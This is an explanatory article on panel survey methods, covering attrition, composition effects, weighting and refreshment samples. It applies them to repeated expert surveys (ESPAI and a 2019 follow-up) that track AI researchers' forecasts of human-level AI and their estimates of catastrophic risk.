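# Repeated-panel surveys for tracking how beliefs about AI risk change

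## What is a panel survey, and what counts as a change in belief?

A panel survey questions the same people more than once, so researchers can see who changed their answer and by how much. Political scientists used one to follow 2,400 voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the 1940 election, and a large American panel study of household income has run since 1968 (Hillygus and Snell, 2015, *Longitudinal Surveys*). Researchers who study opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) adopted the method late. By 2022, at least 19 surveys had asked when machines would match human ability, the first of them published in 1972. But Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Forecasting AI Progress* that they knew of no survey before theirs that had questioned the same respondents again.

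The gap matters when a new survey gives an earlier date for human-level AI than the last one did, and people ask whether the experts have changed their minds. The best-known case is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. ESPAI asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast from the 2022 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, and the 2023 forecast gave it the same chance by 2047. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), writing for the policy institute RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, count this thirteen-year difference as evidence that experts' timelines (their forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability) have shortened.

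AI researchers may have changed their beliefs between the two surveys, but the 2023 survey also had about four times as many respondents as the one before, from six publication venues instead of two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers from the two original venues held much the same opinions as the full sample. The added venues are therefore unlikely to explain the difference in results, but several other explanations remain possible.

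### Fresh samples and returning ones

Survey researchers call each round of a repeated survey a wave. In a repeated cross-section, each wave asks a new sample the same questions. ESPAI and typical election tracking polls work this way. Each wave samples the population at the time, including newcomers. For that reason, the statistician Graham Kalton, in the keynote address to Statistics Canada's *Design and Analysis of Longitudinal Surveys* (1993), rated repeated cross-sections above panels for describing a population at a later date. Half of ESPAI's 2023 respondents had worked in their area of AI for five years or less, so a panel recruited in 2016 would probably have missed most of that half.

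A repeated cross-section cannot show whose beliefs changed. Hillygus and Snell give the example of undecided voters. Polls during a campaign find about 5% of the electorate undecided at any moment, but only a panel can show that it is not always the same 5%. Kalton calls the shift in the overall figure net change, and all the individual movements beneath it gross change. For example, the average HLMI date could stay at 2050 for two consecutive waves while half the field moved their estimates ten years earlier and the other half ten years later.

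A fixed panel, which surveys the same people in every wave, measures both kinds of change among its members. It also measures net change more precisely, because each person's two answers tend to be similar, so much of the variation between people cancels out when one answer is subtracted from the other. Suppose HLMI dates vary between people with a standard deviation of 30 years, and each wave has 100 respondents. With two separate samples, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 4.2 years. With the same 100 people both times, and a correlation of 0.8 between their first and second answers, the standard error falls to √(2 × 30² × (1 − 0.8) / 100), or about 1.9 years. However, a fixed panel represents the population at the time its members joined. Some members also drop out between waves (attrition), and those who stay may differ from those who leave.

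Rotating panels and refreshment samples both combine repeat interviews with new respondents. In a rotating panel, each member serves a fixed number of waves and is then replaced; members of the Canadian Labour Force Survey stay for six months. If a third of the sample changes each time, the organizers can compare the other two thirds with their own earlier answers, and can compare returning members with new ones who answer in the same week. But they can't follow any one person for long. A refreshment sample allows a similar check on a fixed panel. The organizers draw a new sample from the current population and give it the same questionnaire at the same time as the old members. *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (2013) cites an American education study that followed 21,500 eighth graders and added refreshment samples in 1990 and 1992.

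The word "panel" has two meanings in survey research. Polling firms such as YouGov keep an "online panel", a pool of people who have agreed to take surveys, usually for payment. If a firm questions different members of the pool each time, the result is a repeated cross-section, even if the firm calls it a panel survey. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the three-year project that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *Introducing LEAP*, is a panel in the stricter sense because it questions the same people repeatedly.

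### Splitting up an observed change

The difference between two waves has four parts:

observed change = change within the same people + change in who answers + change caused by repeated questioning or altered wording + sampling noise

Made-up numbers show how much the parts can matter. Two hundred researchers give an average HLMI date of 2060. A year later half of them have dropped out and newcomers have taken their places. (Those who left had the same average as those who stayed.) The 100 who stayed now average 2056 and the 100 newcomers average 2040, so the published figure is 2048, and the headline is that experts expect HLMI 12 years sooner. For averages the split between the people who stay and the change in membership is exact:

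observed change = (S₂ − S₁) + j(J₂ − S₂) − l(L₁ − S₁)

S₁ and S₂ are the stayers' averages in the two waves, J₂ is the newcomers' average, L₁ is the leavers' average, and j and l are the shares of newcomers in the second wave and of leavers in the first. In the example this comes to −4 − 8 − 0 = −12. Four of the twelve years come from stayers who gave different answers, and eight from a change in who took the survey. If the organizers also reworded the question, and a test on random halves of the sample found that the new wording alone made answers a year earlier, changes of mind would account for only three years, before allowing for noise.

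Medians can't be split up exactly in this way, and neither can ESPAI's headline dates. Grace and colleagues fit a probability curve to each respondent's answers, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. The sum is exact for the average probability of HLMI by a given year, such as 2050, but only approximate for the year in which that average reaches 50%.

Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011) warn in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts* that when a panel's membership shifts, changes in its average forecast combine changes in individuals' expectations with changes in who belongs to the panel. They recommend following individual forecasters or, if an average is needed, using only a sub-panel with fixed membership.

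A change in who answers, which survey researchers call a composition effect, can reflect a real change in the field's opinion. If many young researchers with short timelines enter the field and nobody already in it changes their mind, it is true that AI researchers now expect HLMI sooner, but false that they have changed their minds. If the same shift appears because worried people were more willing to respond that year, the survey supports neither claim.

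The part due to questioning and wording needs the most care. *Longitudinal surveys methodology* (Lynn, 2005) describes two ways in which taking part in one wave can alter answers in the next, an effect known as panel conditioning. The first interview may change what people do, as when a question about job-hunting methods prompts someone to try a new one. Or it may change only what they report, because they have learned which answers lead to a string of follow-up questions. The first effect can also occur in surveys about AI. A researcher who reads up on AI risk because a survey asked about it has truly changed their mind, but the thousands of colleagues who never received the survey have not, so the change does not belong in the first term.

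The method of analysis can also change a result when the answers stay the same. The 2016 ESPAI responses yield an even-odds date of 2061 with Grace and colleagues' averaging method and 2058 with the method Zhang and colleagues prefer.

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues questioned a fresh sample and also recontacted the 2016 respondents, and the two groups gave different results. The fresh sample's even-odds date was 2060, close to the 2058 found in 2016. Among the 49 matched respondents (people whose answers in both waves could be linked one to one), the date moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, that difference is not statistically significant and could be due to chance. The two groups also answered different questions. The returning group forecast when machines would beat human workers at every task, while the fresh sample forecast when machines would outdo the median paid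 worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The second target is easier, which may have made the fresh sample's date earlier and hidden some of the shift toward later dates.

An event between waves, such as the release of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI surveys, does not need a fifth term. If ChatGPT persuaded researchers that HLMI was closer, their change of mind is already in the first term, and an "event effect" beside it would count the same years twice. The event is a candidate explanation for the size of that term. (It may also affect who bothers to reply, and that share of its influence lands in the second term.)

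### "Twenty-five years from now"

A forecaster can give either the number of years until an event or the year they expect it, and repeating one answer over time changes the other. Someone who says "25 years" in every wave is predicting 2041 in 2016, 2047 in 2022 and 2049 in 2024. Someone who says 2050 in every wave is predicting a shorter wait each time.

A respondent whose predicted date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moves back between surveys has usually changed their mind, but there is an exception. Suppose a person thinks HLMI has a steady 2.7% chance of arriving in any given year. The date by which they give it even odds is then 25 years away today, and if HLMI doesn't arrive, it will still be 25 years away next year. They have learned only that HLMI did not arrive this year, and their picture of the world is otherwise the same. But if someone expects HLMI at the end of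 a definite programme of work and their date slips, their view has changed. A date that slips by some months each year is therefore weak evidence of growing scepticism, and a date that stays fixed may conceal a mild shift toward earlier arrival. People may also write "25" again out of habit because they like round numbers.

The size of a change in a forecast can depend on whether the forecast is measured in years from the survey or as a calendar date. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) reported that the forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 45 years away in 2016 and 37 years away in 2022, and described the timeline as about eight years shorter. As a calendar date, the forecast moved only from 2061 to 2059, and later corrections to the data changed 2059 to 2060, leaving a shift of one year. Both descriptions are accurate, but the calendar date is the better default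 for asking whether experts have changed their minds, because counting years from the survey treats the six years between surveys as a change in opinion.

Comparing surveys often means converting between calendar years and the number of years from the survey date. ESPAI asks some respondents how many years away they expect HLMI to be. A few typed a calendar year such as 2033 instead, and the team subtracted 2023. Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), had people pick a year between 2012 and 5000 or tick "never".

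### Means, medians and answers near zero

That long menu of years skewed the results. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance of HLMI but a mean of 2081, because they could answer far later than the year of the survey but not much earlier. In a group of 100, one person who switches from 2040 to 5000 moves the mean almost 30 years later and barely changes the median. ESPAI's averaged curves largely avoid this problem, because someone who answers "never" adds roughly zero probability to each year, however large a number the analysts enter for them.

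Besides timelines, recurring surveys track the probability of a very bad outcome. ESPAI asks people to divide 100% among several possible long-run effects of HLMI, and gives human extinction as the example of an "extremely bad" one. Answers cluster near zero, but a few people are very worried, so the mean is well above the median. Suppose nine respondents answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 8, 10, 30 and 70%. The median is 5% and the mean is 14%. If the most worried respondent drops from 70% to 25%, the mean falls to 9% and the median stays at 5%. If instead the middle respondent goes from 5% to 8%, the median rises to 8% but the mean rises only to 14.3%.

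ESPAI's real figures followed the first pattern between 2022 and 2023, when the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9% and the median stayed at 5%. The share of respondents who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance also fell, from 48% to 38%, so the change was not only a matter of a few very alarmed people calming down or not replying. The mean and median alone can't show this, nor can they show whether the people who answered in 2022 became less worried or whether less worried people answered in 2023.

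## What have repeat surveys of AI researchers found since 2016?

ESPAI's published results do not all move in the same direction. AI Impacts and academic collaborators ran the 2016 wave, contacting researchers with recent papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2022, AI Impacts contacted authors from the same conferences. The questions have stayed the same apart from some additions and small edits.

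*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that AI Impacts sent about 4,271 invitations for the second wave to a random half of the 2021 authors, because another survey team took the other half. In 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to every 2022 author whose address they could find, adding three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Of 20,066 addresses, 18,459 worked. In a small pilot, people replied much more often when offered $50, so the team offered it to everyone.

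| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey period | 3 May–28 June | 12 June–3 August | 5–24 October |
| Publication venues | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | over 15% | 17% | 15% |
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL by | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
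| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Want society to prioritize AI safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |

FAOL is full automation of labor, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey software put this question to a smaller random group than the HLMI question, so its dates rest on fewer answers: 97 in 2016, 202 in 2022 and 774 in 2023. (Grace and colleagues give the 2016 date as 2136 in one place and 2138 in another.)

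### Which timelines have shortened?

Whether researchers' timelines have shortened since 2016 depends on which row of the table is used. The 50% date for HLMI hardly moved in the six years to 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier in about fourteen months. The 50% date for FAOL moved 28 years later over the first interval and 48 years earlier over the second. The 10% date for HLMI was two years later in 2023 than in 2016, but this is weak evidence of a change in beliefs, since the early part of a forecast has to move later as the years pass without HLMI.

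In every wave, the FAOL date has been more than sixty years later than the HLMI date, which is odd because machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question followed others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, along with a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The two series also suggest different trends from 2016 to 2022.

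Both series fell from 2022 to 2023, and sampling noise is unlikely to explain the drop. Grace and colleagues tested this using respondents who answered in years, averaging their answers after excluding the most extreme ones. The wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022 (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4 years), and the wait for FAOL was 37.5 years shorter (13 to 62). Readers who distrust the original analysis can also use Tom Adamczewski's later one, which AI Impacts announced with open-source code in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2024).

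Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. ESPAI asks when AI will be able to do things such as fold laundry as well as a shop worker or write a song that could reach the American Top 40. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. Compared with 2016, however, 15 of 18 tasks moved later. Forecasts for tasks already expected within ten years can't move much earlier, so a smaller shift is natural. Still, the thirteen-year change was in forecasts for the most distant and abstract milestones, where answers also depend most on how AI Impacts asks the question.

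### The 5% that stayed put

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in every ESPAI wave, but it was less stable than this suggests because many respondents give round numbers. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. If 51% had, the median would have jumped to 10%, which could have been mistaken for a doubling of concern.

Other answers did change, mostly between 2016 and 2022. Over that period, the median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%, and the share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research "much more" priority rose from 14% to 33%. Respondents also gave higher importance and difficulty ratings to the problem that an AI system may pursue exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. In 2023, support for safety research barely rose, and the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell back to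 its 2016 level.

Attitudes to risk shifted while HLMI dates stayed the same, and they stayed level or eased when the dates changed. ESPAI therefore doesn't support reports that treat shorter timelines and growing concern as a single trend.

### The missing 2024 results

The latest survey with published results is from October 2023. Two years later, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that the 2024 results were still coming soon. That FAQ was the newest post on the AI Impacts blog in January 2026, and the group does not appear to have released the results since.

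A new survey doesn't automatically extend the series. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In ESPAI's 2023 wave, 35% of respondents chose slower progress when asked what pace would make them most optimistic for humanity. The large difference between these figures may not reflect a rise in concern, because the 2023 question offered no option to stop, and a person can feel most optimistic about a slower pace without favouring any particular action, or favour action without feeling most optimistic about a slower pace.

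### Six venues in place of two

ESPAI is a repeated cross-section, so each wave surveys a new year's authors, and the 2023 wave also added new venues. Grace and colleagues found that the added venues made little difference, based on a comparison within that wave. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 1,895 had published at NeurIPS or ICML and 1,375 had published only at the added venues. The dates by which the two groups gave HLMI a 50% chance differed by a quarter of a year. The gap was under seven months for all individual tasks and occupations except beating professional testers at all Atari games (4.5 years) and phone banking (1.3 years).

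The two groups' dates for full automation of labour (FAOL) differed by 6.3 years. Grace and colleagues do not state which group gave the earlier date. Even if it was the group from the added venues, adding those venues explains about six of the 48 years by which the FAOL forecast moved earlier, and almost none of the 13-year shift for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

This comparison covers only dates, not the probability of extremely bad outcomes. It also doesn't account for changes within the original two conferences, whose authors differed between 2021 and 2022, or for which of the people invited chose to answer. For 2023, the team looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of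 the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

Most of these traits had no clear link with the forecasts. The exception for timelines was region, with respondents who took their first degree in Asia expecting HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Even replacing a sample that had no such respondents with one made up entirely of them would move the date by roughly 11 years, and the sample's makeup changed far less than that between 2022 and 2023.

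### Are worried researchers more likely to reply?

The more common complaint about ESPAI is that it overstates concern, because about six in seven people ignore the invitation and those who fear AI may be keener to answer it. Grace, of AI Impacts, defends the response rate by citing an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% but the expected rate for lists of more than 20,000 people was around 10%. Another recent survey of AI researchers, of similar size, got 4%. Grace also explains that the software randomly assigns each person one of three versions of the question about human extinction, and that 95% of respondents answered one of them. Some critics had seen that only a quarter of respondents answered a given version and wrongly concluded that the rest had skipped the question.

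On selection, she notes that the invitation describes the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15% of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any. They can see at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. Her best argument is that respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control, a median probability of 5%, the same as the whole sample. Those respondents are unlikely to have signed up out of fear of AI.

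That protects the median, but it does less to protect the mean or the share of people who give at least 10%. Both depend on how many of the respondents who had thought a lot about the issue reply, and that group gave a median of 9%. Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, raised a related worry in the comments on Stein-Perlman's *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022). The 2022 invitation carried the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for warning that AI could destroy humanity. Stein-Perlman, who worked on the survey, replied that the team had no data on whether the logo had skewed the sample. Grace has since said that she tried several combinations of logos and affiliations that year, and that each combination of logos had a response rate between 8% and 9% before reminders. She grants that it was not a careful experiment.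 Even equal response rates would not rule out a skewed sample, since a logo could attract some researchers and put off as many others.

For tracking change, though, a bias matters only if it grows or shrinks. If worried researchers were over-represented to the same degree in 2022 and 2023, the difference between the two surveys would still be about right. There is some reason to doubt that the bias was constant. The 2022 results were widely covered in the press, including in *The New York Times* and *The Economist*, and the 2023 invitation linked to earlier surveys. Grace and colleagues accept that invitees were increasingly likely to know what the survey was about. That could have drawn in worried researchers, or put off sceptical ones who disliked the coverage. In 2024 the team gave people who declined a link for explaining why. Twelve people used it, and two of them said that, among other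 reasons, they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down.

Dropouts are a bigger problem for the comparison. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, and Grace shows that even if the missing 5% were all the least worried people, the median would still be 5%. But in 2022 only 73% finished, and 559 of the 738 respondents answered the question on long-run effects. If the 179 who didn't answer had all put extremely bad outcomes at zero, the 2022 mean would drop from 14% to 10.6%, and the share giving at least 10% would drop from 48% to 36%, slightly below the 2023 figure. The fall in concern between the two waves would mostly disappear. That is very unlikely, since most of these people quit before they reached the question. But a milder version could account for part of the fall, and we can't rule that out from the published figures.

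Two further criticisms matter less for measuring change. The first is that people who write 5% may mean something far smaller. Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that members of the public gave estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace answers that someone who believes the risk is one in a million would write 0 or 1, not 5. If researchers do misuse the scale, they probably misuse it in much the same way each time, so the trend would still hold. The second criticism is that AI Impacts wants to please its funders. Grace replies that money for this work has been easy to find, and that much of it goes to paying respondents so that the sample is less skewed.

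She also concedes that forecasts shift with the wording of the question, and that nobody can be sure what respondents picture when they assign a probability to an "extremely bad" outcome. The questions group extinction with similarly severe disempowerment, and some respondents' written comments mention other dangers. This affects comparisons over time, because a researcher in 2016 and another in 2023 might both answer 5% while thinking of quite different disasters.

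### Going back to the people of 2016

None of this can show whether any individual changed their mind. The only published evidence on that from ESPAI's own respondents is a study by Zhang and colleagues, who ran two surveys side by side in the autumn of 2019. The first went to all 2,652 authors at the 2018 ICML and NeurIPS conferences. It received 524 responses (20%), and 296 of these contained usable forecasts. Most of the other respondents had skipped the forecasting questions. The second went to all 352 respondents from 2016. Eighty-four replied (24%), and the team could match 49 of them to usable answers from both years.

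The new sample's 50% date for HLMI was close to that of 2016, while the matched respondents' date moved from 2062 to 2076. The matched group's combined probability of HLMI by 2050 also fell from 31% to 18%, and the date by which they gave it a 10% chance moved from 2037 to 2042. When Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers between the two years, a gap as large as the observed one appeared about one time in ten, too often to rule out chance.

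The 49 people had answered in two different formats, and the results moved in opposite directions. Twenty-two gave the probability that HLMI would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. Between 2016 and 2019, their average fell from 21% to 11% for 20 years and from 42% to 25% for 40 years. The 40-year drop is large, especially since the period ended three years later in the 2019 survey, so someone with unchanged beliefs would have given the same probability or a slightly higher one. The other 27 gave the number of years until HLMI reached a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Their median for a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40, which moves the date from 2063 to 2059.

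The move to 2076 seems to come almost entirely from 22 people. Tested separately, their change has a p-value of 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least that large about 3% of the time. The other group's p-value is 0.86. Testing two groups gives two chances of a false positive, and doubling the smaller p-value to correct for this raises it to about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The study is therefore only weak evidence that some researchers' timelines lengthened between 2016 and 2019.

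Forecasts for specific tasks showed a similar split. The new sample gave earlier dates than the 2016 sample for 13 of 18 tasks. The forecast for AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller, for example, moved from 2059 to 2034. Dates moved earlier even though the 2019 survey asked when AI would actually achieve each task in public, a harder test than the 2016 question of when a leading lab could do it if it tried. Among returning respondents, those who answered in years moved their forecasts later (p = 0.04), but a joint test across all the tasks found no significant change.

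Views on whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity held steady. Zhang and colleagues turned each person's answers into a score from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good). The 68 people who answered in both years averaged 0.48 in 2016 and almost exactly the same in 2019. This is the only published evidence on whether individual ESPAI respondents changed their minds about the value of advanced AI. It can't show whether fear of the worst case changed, because equal rises in expectations of very good and very bad outcomes would leave the average unchanged. Across all 373 people who answered the question in 2019, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. The median in ESPAI stayed at 5%, so including the 2019 survey adds a dip, though most of the 2019 respondents had read a different definition of HLMI.

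### Why did the two groups part ways?

The first possible explanation is the difference in definitions, since the new sample had the easier target. Its definition covered fewer tasks, set a lower standard, and had no cost requirement. It was slightly more demanding in one way, because only the returning group could assume that science would continue without major disruption. Nobody knows how much later than 2060 the new sample's date would have been under the old definition, because Zhang and colleagues gave each group a different definition instead of assigning the definitions at random.

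Of the 2016 respondents who returned, 14% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not return, and researchers educated in Asia give earlier dates. This helps explain why the returning group's date was already later than the full sample's in 2016 (2062 against 2058), but not why the same people gave even later dates when surveyed again. The new sample also included researchers who had entered the field since the first survey. If these newcomers had shorter timelines, the field's overall forecast could have stayed level while established members' forecasts moved later. However, Grace and colleagues found no significant link in 2023 between how long respondents had been in the field and when they expected HLMI.

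Chance is the other possible explanation, and a strong one with a sample of 49 people. The design was still better suited to the question than any other in the series. AI Impacts first described much of the 2019 data as not directly comparable with its own, because Zhang and colleagues had reworded so many questions. Anderljung replied that the returning respondents had received exactly the questions they saw in 2016, and Stein-Perlman agreed that their answers were "certainly comparable". The one exception was that the tasks came with different year options for those who answered with probabilities. Changes in wording or in who answered do not affect the HLMI comparison for these 49 people.

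### The matched panel that AI Impacts planned

AI Impacts tried to build on this in 2022. Alongside its main survey, it contacted everyone who had completed either the 2016 survey or the 2019 one by Zhang and colleagues, to compare "exactly the same samples of researchers over time". These people got the questions they had answered before, while everyone else got a new random selection. Their survey was also somewhat longer and repeated some of the 2019 questions. Someone who took part in both 2016 and 2019 could have answered the same question a third time, six years after the first.

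The panel could have been far larger than the one in 2019. The 352 respondents from 2016 and the 524 in the new 2019 sample add up to 876 people. If 24% of them had replied, and the same proportion of replies had been usable as in 2019, the panel would have had around 120 matched respondents instead of 49, and its margin of error would have been about a third smaller. The 2019 sample had started with the other definition of HLMI, so not everyone could have been asked about HLMI as ESPAI defines it, but each person would still have answered the same question twice.

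No results from the panel seem to have been published. AI Impacts describes the design on its page about the 2022 survey, last updated in May 2023, but reports no findings there. Grace and colleagues also report none in their journal article on the 2022 and 2023 waves. From 2016 to 2022, the overall HLMI date stayed within a year of where it began. The panel could have shown whether individual researchers' dates were equally stable, or whether established researchers kept moving their dates later, as the 2019 results hint, while newcomers with earlier dates replaced those who left.

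Nobody has published a matched comparison for the thirteen-year fall that followed, either. Some researchers very probably answered both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, because the second went to every author AI Impacts could reach from the same two conferences a year later.

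## How much of a shift comes from people leaving and joining?

Suppose 300 experts give an AI catastrophe an average probability of 10%. When the organizers survey them again a year later, 100 don't reply. Those 100 had averaged 14% in the first survey, while the other 200 had averaged 8%. The 200 who reply again now average 9%. The published average therefore falls from 10% to 9%, even though the average among people who answered both surveys rose by one percentage point.

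In the formula for splitting an observed change, the stayers contribute +1 and the loss of a more worried third contributes a composition effect of −2. Comparing the stayers with themselves removes that effect, but it covers only 200 of the 300 people the organizers wanted to learn about. Any claim about the whole group requires an assumption about what the missing 100 now think, and how safe that assumption is depends on why they left.

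### Why people leave

Attrition does the least harm when it is accidental, for instance when a software fault loses a random third of the invitations. Statisticians call this "missing completely at random". The stayers are then a smaller random sample of the original group, so the results are less precise but not skewed. *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* says that researchers commonly drop the leavers and analyse the rest, which relies on this assumption. The assumption would be a poor one here, because if estimates vary between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, accidental losses would produce a six-point gap between leavers and stayers in only about one in a thousand panels.

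Leaving may instead depend on things the organizers have on file, such as a person's employer, country or first-wave answer. The standard name for this, "missing at random", is confusing because the losses are random only among people with the same recorded traits. Weighting can correct for it. Suppose the 300 consist of 200 less worried experts, who averaged 5% in the first wave, and 100 more worried ones, who averaged 20%. Forty of the less worried and 60 of the more worried leave. Among those who stay, each group's average rises by one percentage point, to 6% and 21%.

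Inverse-probability weighting counts each stayer as one divided by the chance that someone like them stays. The less worried had an 80% chance of staying, so each counts as 1.25 people. The more worried had a 40% chance, so each counts as 2.5. The weighted average is

(160 × 1.25 × 6% + 40 × 2.5 × 21%) / 300 = 11%

The weighted average is one point above the first wave, which is correct if the 60 worried people who left changed their views as much as the 40 who stayed. Weighting makes the estimate less precise because those 40 people now represent 100. Although 200 people replied, the weighted average is about as precise as a plain average of 180 people.

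The third possibility is that people left because of what they had come to believe since the first wave ("not missing at random"). Perhaps the worried researchers who left had become alarmed enough to give up research for campaigning, and would now say 35%. The true average for all 300 would then be 13.8%. Or perhaps they had stopped worrying and lost interest in surveys about AI risk, and would now say 10%. The true average would then be 8.8%, a fall. The stayers' answers and the weights are the same in all these cases. Weights can adjust for first-wave beliefs because those were recorded, but nobody has a record of what the leavers believe now.

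Survey firms often weight responses to match demographic benchmarks, but this is unlikely to be enough. For AI researchers, this weighting would shift the average little in either direction, because weighting by a trait changes an average only if the trait is correlated with the answer. In ESPAI's 2023 wave, most of the traits that Grace and colleagues checked had no clear link with the forecasts.

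### What if the organizers assume nothing?

The organizers could also calculate the range of possible averages without guessing how the leavers would answer. If all 100 leavers now said 0%, the second-wave average for the original 300 would be (200 × 9% + 100 × 0%) / 300 = 6%. If they all said 100%, it would be 39.3%. The average therefore lies between these two figures, whatever made people leave.

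The width of that range is the share of people missing multiplied by the length of the scale, a third of 100 points. Because the range includes 10%, the data alone can't show whether the group became more or less worried. The top of the range assumes that all the leavers have become certain of catastrophe, which nobody believes, but a much weaker assumption is enough to settle the direction of the change. The group's average has risen if the leavers now average more than 12%, and fallen if they average less. They averaged 14% before, so someone who says concern grew only has to argue that the leavers' average fell by less than two points, if at all. People can test that claim against evidence more easily than a general warning that attrition may have biased the results.

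Extreme answers affect medians less than means. If all 100 leavers said 0%, the median of the full group would fall at the 25th percentile of the stayers, and if they all said 100%, it would fall at the 75th, so the true median must lie between those two values. Once half the group is missing, however, the median could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Forecast dates are harder to bound because they have no upper limit. Organizers can get more usable bounds by asking for the probability of HLMI by a fixed year.

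Panels commonly lose half their members. *Reducing Attrition in Phone-based Panel Surveys* (Alrababah, Casalis and colleagues, 2025) collects retention figures for panels in leading political science journals. Online panels typically kept between 56% and 88% of their members after two weeks. After a year or more, retention was mostly between about 40% and 65%, though Margalit's American panel kept 50% after 21 months and only 13% after 32. At 50% retention, the worst-case range for an average probability is 50 percentage points wide. For the 2019 follow-up to ESPAI, which matched 49 of 352 respondents, it would be 86 points wide.

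Some people who miss one wave of a panel return for a later one. Hobbs and Hopkins followed 2,606 Americans from 2012 and reinterviewed 57% of them after 26 months but 60% after 39 months, because they invited the whole original sample to the later wave, including people who had skipped a round. Published retention rates also depend on whether researchers count everyone in the original sample or only the people they tried to reach again. Five years after their first survey in India, Agrawal, Chhatre and Gerber reinterviewed 89% of the villagers they tried to reach, but 72% of the original sample, because they had dropped two localities. Alrababah and colleagues ask researchers to report both rates for every wave, and separately for any refreshment sample.

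### Asking new people about the old ones

A refreshment sample can help estimate what people who left the panel now believe. Suppose the organizers draw new respondents from the same population as the original 300, and the newcomers average 12%. The 200 stayers average 9%, so the 100 leavers must now average 18%, because (200 × 9% + 100 × 18%) / 300 = 12%. The weights had implied 15% for the leavers. The extra three points would mean that leaving was related to a change of mind that first-wave data couldn't show.

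The method needs a lot of people, though. With 300 newcomers and the same standard deviation of 15 points, the newcomers' average has a standard error of about 0.9 points. That error triples when the organizers work back to the leavers, because leavers are only a third of the group. The 18% estimate therefore has a margin of error of about five points either way, which includes 15%. Reducing the leavers' standard error to one point would take about 2,000 newcomers.

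Even a very large refreshment sample can't show how many leavers changed their minds. Suppose 300 people answer the first wave, 100 of them leave before the second, and anyone who puts the risk at 10% or more counts as "worried". In the first wave, 60 of the 100 leavers were worried. In the second wave, 55 of the 200 stayers are worried, and so are 45% of the newcomers. Applying the newcomers' 45% to the original 300 gives 135 worried people, so 80 of the leavers must be worried now. Perhaps 20 of them started worrying and nobody stopped, or perhaps 40 started and 20 stopped. Each person falls into one of eight groups (worried before or not, worried now or not, stayed or left), and the two samples give only seven equations for the sizes of those groups.

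The missing equation has to come from an assumption. *Combining Panel Data Sets with Attrition and Refreshment Samples* (Hirano, Imbens and colleagues) assumes that a person's old and current answers may each affect the odds of leaving, but that the combination of the two has no further effect. If the stayers divide into 35 who were worried both times, 5 who stopped, 20 who started and 140 who never were, then about 21 leavers started worrying and one stopped. The method also lets researchers test whether recorded traits are enough to explain attrition, which they can't do with a panel alone. The assumption fails when people who switch sides are especially likely to leave, a real possibility in AI, where a researcher might change their mind about the danger and then change jobs.

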